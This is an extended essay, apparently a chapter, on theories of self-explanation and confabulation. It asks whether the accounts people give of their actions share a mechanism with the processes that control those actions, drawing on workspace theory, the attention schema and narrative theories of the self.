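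In *The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self*, Hirstein (2011) identifies the homunculus with the brain's executive processes. He notes that Descartes described himself as a thing that doubts, affirms, denies and wills, which reads like a list of executive functions. Hume looked inside himself for a self and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love and hatred. Hirstein thinks Hume failed because people are aware of what executive processes produce but not of the processes themselves, and that this is also why people credit the work to a single inner being. But Hume's failure is weak evidence for a hidden self, because he would have found the same thing if there were no self.

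These theories separate control from conscious experience, but not necessarily from explanation. If the homunculus produces the woman's silent speech as well as her movements, a single system may both close the window and compose her reason for closing it. Her experience of the reason would be like the robot's screen, which displays a message that other parts have written. Crick and Koch therefore leave the *same mechanism* sense open, at least for reasons that the homunculus composes.

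Oakley and Halligan's theory in *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017) has the same feature, although it seems to separate the explaining system from the controlling one more sharply than any other theory. They divide what people ordinarily call consciousness into *personal awareness*, which is the experience of being conscious, and its content, the *personal narrative*, which is a continuously updated account of what a person is perceiving, thinking, intending and doing. They argue that neither controls anything, and compare personal awareness to a rainbow, which accompanies physical processes in the atmosphere but has no effect on them.

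In their model, a non-conscious "central executive structure" is the controlling system. It selects the results of brain activity most relevant to the current task and combines them into the narrative, much as Gazzaniga's interpreter builds a story. It corrects the narrative to keep it consistent, inserts an intention close in time to each movement, and stores parts of the result in autobiographical memory. It also gives the narrative a central character, the self. They share this idea with Dennett's later work, which treats the self as a kind of useful fiction.

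They cite Libet's experiments and studies of hypnosis as evidence. In one hypnosis study, people moved a hand after an experimenter suggested that a pulley was moving it. They experienced the movement as involuntary, and their brain activity resembled that of people whose hand really was being moved. This study is better evidence than Libet's experiments, since random fluctuations may explain much of the brain activity he recorded. The hypnosis study shows that people can perform an action while sincerely describing it as something that happened to them. Their story is therefore separate from the real source of the movement, but the study does not show that stories have no effect on what people do next.

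Oakley and Halligan themselves allow for such an effect. They call the stored narrative "an important reference point for future action", and say that the executive structure can take in what the person has said aloud. If the woman remembers closing the window because of the traffic, and at the next meeting picks a seat away from the street, then on their model her executive structure used the stored explanation to choose the seat. The narrative cannot process information, but it can still affect behaviour, as a shopping list affects what people buy. So they deny *mutual influence* in the sense of a narrative that intervenes by itself, but leave open the ordinary kind, in which one process writes an account and another reads it later. Because the same executive structure produces both the behaviour and the account, they also leave open the *same mechanism* sense.

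The claim about awareness is much harder to test than the claim about the narrative, because experimenters can change what people remember about their reasons and watch what they do, but cannot remove the experience and leave everything else in place. Oakley and Halligan also accept an odd consequence of the claim, which is that people's awareness does not cause them to talk about it. The woman would say "I'm aware of the noise" even if she had no experience of it. In *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, their defence of this position, Halligan and Oakley (2021) concede that the position is counterintuitive. As Clapson (2018) notes in a commentary on *Chasing the Rainbow*, the idea that mental processes begin unconsciously is old, and Lancelot Law Whyte traced it back to about 1700. Oakley and Halligan mainly add the narrative and a purpose for it. They think people benefit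 from having a narrative because they can share it, which helps others to predict their behaviour and learn from them.

### Reasons for an audience

If explanations exist to be shared, their usefulness may depend less on whether they are accurate than on whether other people accept them. The psychologist Robert Kurzban takes this view in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He thinks the mind consists of many specialised systems with none in overall charge, and that the one that speaks for the rest serves to make the person look good. Like Dennett, he compares this system to a press secretary. Dennett's Nessen was ignorant because of how the White House was arranged, but Kurzban thinks ignorance can also be an advantage, since a press secretary who has never heard about a scandal can deny it without lying.

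Kurzban therefore denies the *same mechanism* sense and expects *agreement* to fail when the truth would be embarrassing. Some of the mistakes described earlier fit this account. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice may have been protecting their reputation as sensible people. Other mistakes don't fit, and simple ignorance explains them better. Nobody in Maier's experiment looked better for crediting the useless hint instead of the real one, and students gained nothing by claiming that a power saw had lowered their ratings of a film.

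Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber put more weight on persuasion. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people reach most of their conclusions by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, mainly to justify themselves and convince others. If so, people should judge their own reasons less strictly than other people's. Mercier tested this in a 2016 study with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the researchers behind the swapped photographs, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they judged what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong.

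The result supports the claim that people check reasons more strictly when they think the reasons are someone else's. It doesn't show that the reasons played no part in their original answers, because a person can be persuaded by a bad argument and notice its flaws later. The broader claim, that giving reasons evolved for this purpose, is harder to test because an experiment can only show how people use reasons now.

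Justifying behaviour to others can also encourage accuracy, because people have some incentive to offer true explanations when their audience can check them. A colleague who was in the room, for example, can check whether the traffic was loud, and he may know that the woman never complains about noise. A system that evolved to satisfy an audience might therefore be fairly accurate about public causes and careless about private ones.

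Murray and a colleague apply similar reasoning to confabulation. They think its benefits in healthy people are a better starting point than researchers' usual view that it is a malfunction, and they look for those benefits in social life. Social benefits would help explain why people so readily give a reason when they don't have one, but we can't infer from those benefits which processes produce confabulation.

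Mercier and Sperber deny that the reasons people give normally cause what they justify, but they allow for *mutual influence*. On their view, someone who gives a reason also makes a commitment. Once the woman has blamed the traffic, her colleagues will expect her to mind the noise next week too, and they may trust her explanations less if she sits happily beside an open window.

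## Which theories give explanation and control a shared basis?

One family of theories holds that people can often say what they are responding to because speech and planning draw on the same information. Another holds that people look for their reasons after acting, and mainly for an audience. If so, speech and action may have little in common at the moment of acting.

### A store with many readers

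The psychologist Bernard Baars set out *global workspace theory* in a 1988 book. He described the mind as many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or locating sounds, that run unconsciously and in parallel. The global workspace is a limited-capacity store whose contents become available to all these processes at once. Baars thinks a person is conscious of whatever is in it.

For the woman at the window, the mechanism would work roughly like this:

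1. Several processes produce results at the same time. One registers the traffic, another the temperature and another her colleague's voice.
2. The results compete to enter the workspace. Loud or sudden events have an advantage, and so does anything that bears on her current goals.
3. One result wins, say "the traffic is too loud", and briefly keeps the others out.
4. The workspace broadcasts the winner to the processes for memory, evaluation, planning and speech.
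5. Planning uses it to choose an action, and speech can use it to answer her colleague.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed how a brain might do this. In their version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres that connect the prefrontal cortex with parietal and higher sensory areas. When attention amplifies a strong signal, these neurons excite one another, and their activity rises suddenly and sustains itself. The researchers call this *ignition*. A weaker signal dies away, though it may first influence specialised processes, much as unseen shapes slightly delayed people's responses.

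This is a *shared representation*. Changing what is in the workspace would change both what the woman does and what she says, but she could still close the window if a stroke took away her speech. Planning and speech remain separate processes, so the theory does not support the *same mechanism* sense.

It also does not guarantee that her explanation is right. Suppose the noise enters her workspace first and the cold a second later, and planning acts on the cold. Speech has received both, but the broadcast does not record which one planning used. She would have to infer that, and the noise might seem the better reason.

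Some of the control also happens outside the workspace. In a passage Hirstein quotes, Baars compares consciousness to a bright spot on a stage. Attention is the spotlight, and an unconscious director tries to control both the spotlight and the actors. The woman could then report what she was conscious of but not why her attention had been directed to it. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* goes further and objects that the workspace is only a passive store that holds a little information for a few seconds, too little for complex problems. Baars can answer that the processes reading the store solve the problems. But then most of what needs explaining about executive control is in those processes, and broadcasting explains only how they get the same information.

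### Available for reasoning, action and speech

Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) gives the best-known definition of this kind of availability. It separates *phenomenal consciousness*, which is experience itself, from *access consciousness*. A state is access-conscious if being in it makes its content "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

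Block allows that a state can be available for some of the three uses without the others. He thinks that all three together are enough for access consciousness but that speech is not necessary, because he wants chimpanzees to have access-conscious states. He treats reportability as the least important of the three, though often the best practical guide. In his reply to Dennett, *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block leaves speech out of the definition and calls reportability a symptom. But *In defense of a distinction*, Phillips's look back after thirty years, lists report alongside reasoning and action.

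If report is part of the definition of access consciousness, every access-conscious state is by definition available to both explanation and control. If report is instead a symptom of access consciousness, researchers have to find out whether the information that guides a person's actions is also available for speech.

Blindsight shows why Block requires that the content be available because the person is in that particular state. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason with it until he hears himself say "vertical" and believes it. He is then relying on a different state, the belief that came from hearing his own answer. This is *mutual influence*, with speech informing later control, and Block's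 definition distinguishes it from a shared representation.

Stoljar (*In Praise of Poise*) reads "poised" as a disposition, so a content can be poised for a use without ever being put to it. The noise and the cold may both have been poised to send the woman to the window. Knowing that both were access-conscious, her colleague can tell which reasons she could have acted on and mentioned, but not which one moved her. A person can therefore confabulate even when she mentions only things that were access-conscious.

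### A gateway to the executive

Block illustrates his distinction with a model that the psychologist Daniel Schacter published in 1989. Specialised modules process information such as faces, words and locations. They send their results to a box labelled "phenomenal consciousness", which combines them and passes them to an executive system that directly controls reasoning, reporting and action. The modules also have a route to the response systems that bypasses both consciousness and the executive system.

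On this model, damage to the route from a visual module to consciousness would produce blindsight. The patient's executive system never receives the information that the line is vertical, so he says he saw nothing. But the module can still make his guess more accurate through the direct route. Similar damage would explain why some people who cannot recognise faces can guess whether an unfamiliar-looking face belongs to Reagan or Bush.

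People with alexia can no longer read a word at a glance and have to work through it letter by letter. Branch Coslett and Eleanor Saffran found that such patients guessed words better after seeing them for a quarter of a second than for two seconds. Block suggests that two seconds gives the executive system time to start spelling the word out, which stops the module from controlling the answer. He calls these explanations highly speculative.

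Martha Farah objected that if information could bypass the consciousness module, some patients with blindsight should perform as well as people with normal sight, but none do. Block replied that the module may do some of the processing, just as a computer that runs on water pressure would not work properly without the water.

Schacter's model separates consciousness from control but keeps reporting and control together, much as Dennett's flow chart did. The gateway supplies a shared representation, which the executive system uses to choose both what to do and what to say. Within the executive system, explanation and control could therefore share a basis in the *same mechanism* sense. But if a module or a habit produced an action by the direct route, information about it would reach the executive only from outside, through the person noticing what she was doing. Block uses the model only as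 an illustration and doubts that there must be a single executive or a separate module for consciousness.

### A sketch of one's own attention

Workspace theory and Schacter's model both concern information about the world, such as a noise or a face. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain also needs information about itself. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) explains why.

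Graziano and Webb define attention as a competition between signals in the brain. The winning signal has more influence on memory, decisions and movement. A loud noise can win because it is loud, but a person's goals can also bias the competition. Controlling this process is difficult because outside events keep disturbing it. A simple internal model should help, as a forward model helps with movement. The brain already keeps a model of the body, the *body schema*, which tracks the position of the limbs. If someone leaves her left hand under a table for a few minutes, the model becomes less precise, and she finds it hard to point to that hand from above the table. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention, the *attention schema*.

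The schema would also let people report their awareness. Suppose the woman is attending to the traffic. Her visual and auditory systems represent the traffic, and her body schema represents her. From these two models she could report facts about the traffic or about herself, but not that she is aware of the traffic. To report that, she needs the attention schema, which represents the relation between her and the traffic. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review, gives the same account of the theory, in which people consult the schema whenever they have to report what they are conscious of.

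One model would therefore serve both control and report, even if it were a caricature. The schema leaves out neurons, electrical signals and the competition between them, because directing attention doesn't require those details. It represents attention as something like an invisible power to take hold of an object with the mind. Graziano and Webb think this is why people sincerely describe their awareness as non-physical.

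A schematic map of an underground railway helps passengers find their way and give directions, but it doesn't show distances accurately. Similarly, reports based on the attention schema could be right about what a person is attending to but wrong about what attention is. Explanation and control can therefore share a representation even when the explanation is partly wrong, because the error is in the representation they share.

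The schema covers only part of what a self-explanation needs. It might let the woman say that she was listening to the traffic, but not that the traffic made her get up. Graziano and Webb suggest that people also use the schema to predict their own behaviour. For example, someone on a diet who knows how her attention works will avoid standing next to the desserts. According to *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), the theory also predicts that the schema helps people follow what others are attending to. This resembles Carruthers's view that people read their own minds with the system they use to read other people's, but here the system also helps to control the mind it describes.

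### Attention without awareness

If awareness depends on a model that helps to control attention, people should still be able to attend to things they are unaware of, but with less control. Several experiments fit this prediction. In one by Peter McCormick, a cue appeared on one side of a screen to signal that the target would probably appear on the other side. When people saw the cue, they could move their attention to the other side. When they did not see it, their attention stayed with the cue and they did worse.

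Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues had people identify letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved around the edge. The dots disrupted the task most when their motion was too faint to notice. When the motion was stronger, people could apparently suppress the distraction. In *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, Webb, Kean and Graziano used a mask to hide a cue from some participants. The cue attracted attention whether or not people were aware of it, but their attention then behaved differently depending on whether they were aware.

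None of these results requires a model of attention. McCormick's participants had to apply a rule about the cue, which nobody can do if the cue has not reached planning. Workspace theory predicts the same failure. Tsushima's result is the most striking, because one might expect a weaker stimulus to have a weaker effect. The dots may have been strong enough to interfere but too weak to trigger a process that suppresses distractions, in which case the brain lacked information about the dots rather than about its own attention.

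Experiments with hidden coloured cues provide contrary evidence. Brain recordings showed that people suppressed a distracting colour about as strongly whether or not they were aware of the cue. So lack of awareness impairs some kinds of control but not others, and the theory does not yet predict which.

Simulations can test the theory's claim about control more directly, because a programmer can add or remove the schema. In 2021, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an artificial agent to follow a falling ball and catch it with a paddle. The agent learned to control its attention only if it had a built-in record of where its attention was. In 2024, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues asked whether an agent could develop such a record on its own (*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*).

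In their version, the ball is a black pixel that moves down a small grid. At each step, any of the other pixels may turn black at random, which hides the ball. The agent can move a window, its "attention", inside which there is no such noise. It gains half a point for each step on which the window contains the ball and loses half a point otherwise. Another two points depend on the catch. The agent also has a separate display with a black square that it can move. The square starts in the same position as the window, but the two can move independently.

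These are the agent's average scores when each pixel had a 50% chance of turning black:

| What happens to the square | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to move it | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| It always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| It moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| It disappears after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| The agent never has it | −0.39 | −0.84 |

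The agent clearly relied on the square, though the square did not follow the window exactly. Piefke and colleagues trained another network to locate the window, and it succeeded 60% of the time from the main grid alone and 81% of the time when it also had the square. Imprecise information about attention was as useful to the agent as a perfect copy. This is good evidence that a simplified model of attention can be enough to control it.

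The square was most useful at moderate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window stood out and the agent hardly needed the square, but the square's position still carried information about the window. This is a weakness in the evidence, because Piefke and colleagues count anything that carries such information as a schema, whether or not the agent needs it. Some of the information was also there from the start. When the square moved at random, a network could locate the window from the square's position 40% of the time, compared with 61% after learning.

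The larger limit is that the simulated agent never reports anything. The simulation supports the claim that a rough model of attention can improve control, but a critic could accept that claim and still think that people's reports of awareness don't come from such a model. To test the link in people, an experimenter would need to alter a person's model of attention while keeping the stimulus the same, then see whether control and report change together.

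### Executive processes and what they work on

Hirstein, who identifies the self with executive processes that people cannot observe directly, also supports his view with anatomy. Areas towards the back of the brain combine information from the senses into representations of the world, while executive processes in the front compare, evaluate and use these representations. Large bundles of fibres carry signals in both directions between the back and the front.

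If he is right, the woman can report the noise her executive processes worked on and the decision they produced, but has to infer how they got from one to the other. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar line between intermediate results and the process itself. Hirstein asks whether anyone can cleanly separate the processes from the representations, and that may be the weak point. A rule such as "always take the larger home" is a representation, but it is also part of how a person decides while she follows it. The people who reported the weights they had given to features of homes may have been reporting such rules.

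### Does it help to be conscious of a state?

Most of these theories assume that a state guides behaviour better if it is conscious. The philosopher David Rosenthal disagrees. In *Consciousness and its function* (Rosenthal, 2008), he distinguishes what a state does from what consciousness adds to it. The woman's belief that the traffic is loud sends her to the window because of its content, and Rosenthal thinks it would do so whether or not she was conscious of having it.

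This follows from his theory of consciousness. He thinks a mental state is conscious when the person has a *higher-order thought*, a separate thought that she is in that state. When she tells her colleague that the noise was bothering her, her words express the higher-order thought, but the original belief controlled her behaviour. Explanation and control therefore depend on different states, and the higher-order thought can be false, as he thinks it is when people confabulate.

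He applies the argument to executive control. Two conflicting desires can compete unmonitored until the one with stronger connections to the person's other beliefs and desires wins. (Norman and Shallice's schemas compete in a similar way.) Even if something does monitor the conflict, it needs to register only that the two states clash. It does not need a higher-order thought, which would represent the person as being in one of those states.

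Mental arithmetic looks like a counterexample, because people add more reliably when they do it consciously. Rosenthal attributes the improvement to putting the steps into words, which makes the sum easier because people learn the rules of arithmetic by saying them. Putting the steps into words also makes the thoughts conscious, but only as a by-product. Dennett had explained the pianist's improved trill in much the same way.

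Rosenthal's experimental evidence has weakened since he wrote. He relies partly on Libet's experiments, which Schurger's model of random fluctuations has made much less convincing. He also cites a 2006 study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people made better complex choices without conscious deliberation. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage in a large experiment in 2015. The argument from content doesn't depend on either result.

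Rosenthal's argument also covers only thoughts, desires and intentions, not perceptions. He accepts that being conscious of these states has some effects, but thinks the effects are too small and varied to be of much benefit. A supporter of workspace theory could accept nearly all of this, because on that theory a state is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to many processes. Rosenthal does not deny that it is useful for many processes to have the same information, only that this makes a state conscious. Much of the dispute is therefore about what consciousness is, and it does not affect the claim that speech and planning use the same content.

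One of Rosenthal's own examples fits his view less well. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed people a word such as "reason", then asked them to complete "rea–" with any *other* word. People who had consciously seen the word mostly managed this, but people who had not tended to write "reason". Rosenthal points out that the instruction was to avoid words they had seen, and the second group did not think they had seen any. This explanation is fair, but it implies that higher-order thoughts play a part in control. Rosenthal himself writes that the intention to follow the instruction interacts mainly with people's thoughts about having seen the words.

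In many everyday tasks, people use a representation of their own state to decide what to do, and could use the same one to explain themselves. A driver may stop because she thinks she is getting tired, and a nurse may reread a label because she feels unsure. Graziano's attention schema would be a simpler case. *Illusionism Big and Small* counts his theory as a kind of higher-order theory, although the schema is not a deliberate thought. If the schema does improve control, at least one representation of a person's own mind has the kind of benefit that Rosenthal doubts.

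### The front of the brain

Hirstein leaves open whether a representation can be conscious without interacting with executive areas. Dehaene's version of workspace theory implies that it cannot, and gives the prefrontal cortex a central part in consciousness. In experiments, prefrontal activity increased when people noticed a stimulus, which for a long time seemed to support this view. But the participants usually had to report what they noticed, so the activity might have come from preparing the report.

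In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people a different image in each eye, which makes them see first one image and then the other. The researchers could tell which image a person was seeing from eye movements and pupil size, so nobody had to report it by pressing a button. Frontal activity linked to switches between the images fell sharply when people only watched. This suggests that much of the frontal activity in earlier studies had to do with reporting.

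Some prefrontal activity remains when no report is required, though. In 2022, Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in a similar experiment without reports, and could still tell from the activity which image the animal was seeing. A person or monkey with nothing to report may still think about the images, so removing the report does not remove everything else the prefrontal cortex might be doing.

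The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of workspace theory and of *integrated information theory* for the largest test so far. On the second theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and it probably arises mainly towards the back of the cortex. Both sides agreed in advance which results would count against them, and neutral teams collected the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 256 people. Most had brain scans or magnetic recordings, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull.

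Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. In each block, they looked for two targets. If the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and symbols were irrelevant, though plainly visible. This let the researchers study what the brain does when people see something they do not have to report or act on.

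A computer reading electrodes in prefrontal areas could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The distinction carried over between relevant and irrelevant pictures, as workspace theory predicted. But it lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, whereas in areas at the back accuracy stayed above 95% for about as long as the picture was on the screen. In the electrode and scan data, only areas at the back showed which way a face was turned. Magnetic recordings from the front gave 35% accuracy on this, where guessing would give 33%, and even that signal may have leaked from other areas.

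Workspace theory did worse on timing. Its supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the workspace has to update each time. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when pictures appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. An exploratory search found one electrode that showed a pair, but earlier than predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the method was sensitive enough to detect responses to vanishing pictures in other areas.

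The results for communication between brain areas were mixed. The measure chosen in advance did not support workspace theory, but another measure found brief links between prefrontal and picture-selective areas at about the predicted time. Integrated information theory also failed a central test, because the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation it predicts among areas at the back of the brain. The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

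These results weaken the claim that everything a person sees enters a prefrontal workspace. Participants could surely have said which way a face was turned if someone had asked, yet the researchers found little or no sign of this information in prefrontal activity. It may have stayed at the back of the brain, ready for speech or planning to use, which would make it poised, in Block's sense, without having been broadcast. Explanation and control could still share a representation, but a different one from the prefrontal broadcast that Dehaene describes.

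The experiment could not test that idea, because participants only pressed a button for targets and never explained a choice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proposes further tests in mice and non-human primates. Experimenters can interfere with an animal's brain much more precisely than with a person's, so they can find out which brain activity its actions depend on. However, the animal cannot tell them why it acted.

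## Can an agent's running account of itself steer the agent?

Speech and planning could draw on the same information without speech having any effect on planning. A person would then describe her own life the way a commentator describes a match, and she would have acted the same way if she had said nothing. Dennett's later work on the self comes close to this view. His critics think that a person's account of herself sometimes changes what she does.

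### A robot that writes novels

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares a self to an object's centre of gravity. A lamp's centre of gravity helps explain why the lamp doesn't tip over, but it has no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the lamp apart. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a mistake to think the atom was the centre of gravity. Dennett thinks people make the same mistake when they look for the self in the brain. In his view, a self is the main character in the story a person tells about her life. She and others use this character to make sense of what she does.

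Dennett argues that a story doesn't need a real self to tell it, using a thought experiment about a computer that is not conscious but can write novels, one of which begins "Call me Gilbert". He then gives the computer wheels and a television camera, and the novel starts to match what happens to the robot. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, a character who resembles the attacker soon hits Gilbert in the story. When the robot gets stuck in a locked closet, it calls for help and later sends its rescuer a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Dennett insists that the computer still knows nothing about the world, not even that it is inventing a character. He thinks the same is true of a human brain.

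In an essay with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, Dennett also denies that the character corresponds to a controller in the brain. A termite colony builds mounds, explores its territory and raids other colonies as though it had a plan, but each termite only does its own work, influenced by the others. A brain might produce organised behaviour in the same way, from many subsystems with none in charge. The "I" in a person's story would then refer to a controller that doesn't exist, though treating her as if she had one would still help people predict her behaviour.

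Gilbert's story follows events and seems to play no part in causing them. But in the same paper, Dennett describes how speech could affect the speaker. Adapting an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, he imagines an early human who was used to asking others for help and one day asked a question when nobody was there. He heard his own question, and the answer came to him. One part of his brain could already solve the problem, but the question could reach it only through his ears. Dennett offers this as speculation about how thinking in words began. If he is right, what people say to themselves can change what they do, and that should include what they say about themselves.

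### Making the story true

In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman (2005) agrees with Dennett that people invent the character at the centre of their story. But he thinks the character is real, because the person who invents it also acts it out.

Velleman starts from a gap in Dennett and Humphrey's account of multiple personality disorder, which psychiatrists now call dissociative identity disorder. They suggest that different subsystems take over a patient's speech at different times, so that she sounds like several people. But these patients reportedly also change their walk, posture, handwriting and pursuits. If the brain were only a collection of independent subsystems, a patient could walk like one personality while talking like another, because different subsystems could control her feet and her mouth. Velleman concludes that speech and movement must influence each other. The case histories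 are weak evidence for this, but he can make the same point with Gilbert.

A robot that can thank people for letting it out of a closet should also be able to warn them before it goes back in: "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door." The warning is useful only if the robot then goes there, since otherwise people will look for it in the wrong place. So the robot needs a disposition to do what it has said, as well as to say what it has done. Suppose it has one, and its batteries are low:

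1. One routine pushes the robot towards the supply closet to fetch batteries. Another pushes it towards the library to collect a book for someone in the department.
2. A narrative module keeps the story up to date. It records which routines are running and where each would send the robot.
3. The module looks for the continuation that makes most sense of the story so far, and announces, "I'm heading for the supply closet."
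4. The disposition to keep the story true adds its weight to the battery routine.
5. The battery routine now outweighs the library routine, and the robot goes to the closet.

If the module had announced the library, the library routine would have received the extra weight, and the robot would have gone there instead. Because either announcement would have come true, Velleman thinks that the module can literally decide where the robot goes, and that Gilbert has as much free will as a human being.

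Velleman thinks people make announcements of this kind all the time. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" to get herself moving. Someone whose hand is hovering over a dish of sweets says "No, I won't" to stop himself taking one. The story can also guide behaviour by naming a feeling. Suppose the robot is locked in and reports that it is getting frightened. Breaking down the door continues that story better than backing up its hard disk would, so the narrative module and the fear routine both make it more likely to break down the door. Velleman cites experiments in which people acted out emotions they had been led to attribute to themselves, though one of these is Schachter and Singer's disputed adrenaline study.

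Gilbert is most like the delivery robot whose planner reads its trip log, so its case is one of *mutual influence*. Changing the announcement can change where Gilbert goes, but disabling the narrative module would not stop Gilbert, because the stronger routine would still control it. But when the routines are closely matched, the narrative module both settles where Gilbert goes and produces the explanation, so Velleman's account comes close to the *same mechanism* sense.

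An announcement can make itself true only if it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. A woman who says "I'm going to close the window" may close it partly because she said so. But if she closed it because of the cold, she can't change that by blaming traffic noise afterwards. At most, she can make traffic noise matter more to her next time. Velleman's argument is mainly about announcements, whereas most of the explanations that psychologists have tested concern choices people had already made.

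Even an announcement that comes true may not give the right reason. Gilbert could say it was going to the library for the view, but go there because someone wanted a book. Velleman thinks a good narrator must include the causes of events, and the announcement itself will often be one of them. Strictly, Gilbert should say that it is going to the closet partly because it has just said so. Velleman thinks people understand this when they make commitments, but they seldom mention it when they explain what they did.

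### A ship that steers by a map of itself

The philosopher Jenann Ismael also thinks Dennett gives the story too small a part. Her example in *Saving the Baby* (Ismael, 2006) is a ship, including its crew, instruments and computers. The crew take sightings and readings, and the computer uses them to place a small model of the ship on a map. It compares this position with the destination, works out possible routes and orders a heading. The crew carry out the order without understanding it or knowing where the ship is. As the ship moves, they take new readings and the cycle repeats.

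Nobody on this ship has to look at the map and decide. A screen in the main cabin displays it, but the ship would sail just as well without the screen. What matters is that information from every instrument comes together in one place, and that the result guides the ship. Ismael contrasts this arrangement with two others:

| System | What happens to information from the senses | What controls movement |
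|---|---|---|
| Self-organising, like a termite colony | Separate streams go straight to separate motor systems | Each motor system responds on its own |
| Navigating, like the ship | It goes onto a central map, which the system uses to deliberate | The decisions reached by deliberating |
| Dennett's, as Ismael reads him | It goes onto a central map, which the system uses to deliberate | Subsystems that bypass the deliberation |

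The third system collects information, weighs its options and states a decision, but the decision has no effect on its movements. Ismael calls the self-description in this system an "idle wheel". She objects that the machinery for producing it takes a lot of resources, and that evolution does not usually maintain such machinery unless it brings a benefit. A map that guides behaviour is beneficial because it lets a creature respond differently to the same stimulus when its situation changes. A record of the creature's own past is also useful, since without one it could not keep promises or carry out long plans.

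Ismael's argument that a self-description wouldn't be worth maintaining if it didn't steer the agent is the weaker part of her case. It could still be useful by persuading or reassuring other people, which is what Kurzban, and Mercier and Sperber, think explanations are for. Ismael could reply that an audience soon stops believing someone whose behaviour doesn't match her story. But then the story is useful partly because the agent acts on it, so it does help steer her.

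Her comparison also leaves out something self-explanation needs, because a ship's map shows where the ship is but not why it turned. If the map feeds both the screen and the steering, it is a *shared representation*, but explaining a turn would also require a record of how the computer chose it. Ismael says that human maps do include a person's history and states of mind, though she adds in a note that this record may not be very accurate. She suggests that people's records of their own decisions, like companies' explanations to shareholders, may help them judge whether they can endorse a decision and should repeat it. So on her account, a person's description of her present situation could guide her well even if her explanations of past decisions had low fidelity.

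Ismael admits that Dennett does not always treat an agent's story about itself as having no effect on what the agent does. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes how people strengthen their resolve by reminding themselves of the benefits of an unpleasant task. His example of the early human who answered his own question is also hard to reconcile with the view that the story has no effect. Dennett can deny that the brain has a single controller and still accept that the story affects behaviour, so he is closer to Velleman and Ismael than his termite comparison suggests.

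Ismael compares an agent's story about itself to a ruling of the US Supreme Court. The justices may argue for months, but the court has not decided anything until someone announces the decision on its behalf. The announcement makes the decision, which belongs to the whole court, not to the spokesperson. In the same way, she thinks, a decision that a person announces to herself belongs to the whole person, not to the machinery that put it into words. The comparison works well for decisions but not for their causes, because announcing a ruling doesn't settle what led each justice to vote as she did.

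### The self as an explanation

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has made a related proposal in an online forum. She treats a person as a *reinforcement-learning agent*, which learns to act in ways that bring it more reward, and suggests that part of a person's reward depends on having an explanation of their own behaviour. Other people may ask for one at any time, for example to decide whether they can trust the person. Someone who waited to be asked might be too slow or might have forgotten the relevant facts, so people produce explanations continuously. On Kosoy's account, people first did this to deal with others, and came to want an explanation for its own sake.

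People learn what counts as a good explanation from their culture, starting with parents who ask children to explain themselves. Kosoy compares the explanation to a proof and the culture to the axioms it has to start from. A person's explanation has to fit what she has already done, and she then has to act consistently with it. A boy who says he gave away half his sweets because he likes to be fair will have trouble explaining himself if he then keeps a whole cake. Kosoy thinks this may be the main way a culture's moral norms become part of people's own preferences. She identifies the self with the explanation, rather than with the agent or any process inside it.

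This is a clear case of *mutual influence*, and it gives a reason for the disposition that Velleman builds into Gilbert. But it is only a conjecture, and one of its premises looks doubtful. Some people in Johansson's experiment explained choosing a face they had rejected, and they could not have prepared those explanations. So people can apparently produce explanations quickly on demand, at least if the explanations don't have to be accurate.

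A person who wants her account of herself to match her behaviour can change either one. The students who misremembered their earlier opinions on busing changed their account. If that is easier than changing behaviour, a desire for consistency may do more to make people revise their accounts than to make them behave reliably.

### How much behaviour the story reaches

Menary (2008), in *Embodied Narratives*, objects that skilled people don't need a story to guide their actions. A learner driver may rehearse the order in which to use the clutch and the gear stick, but a running commentary would hinder an experienced driver. Menary thinks stories are useful mainly when people deliberate about what to do or need to interrupt a routine. This agrees with the experiments in which typists typed badly when they had to attend to their hands.

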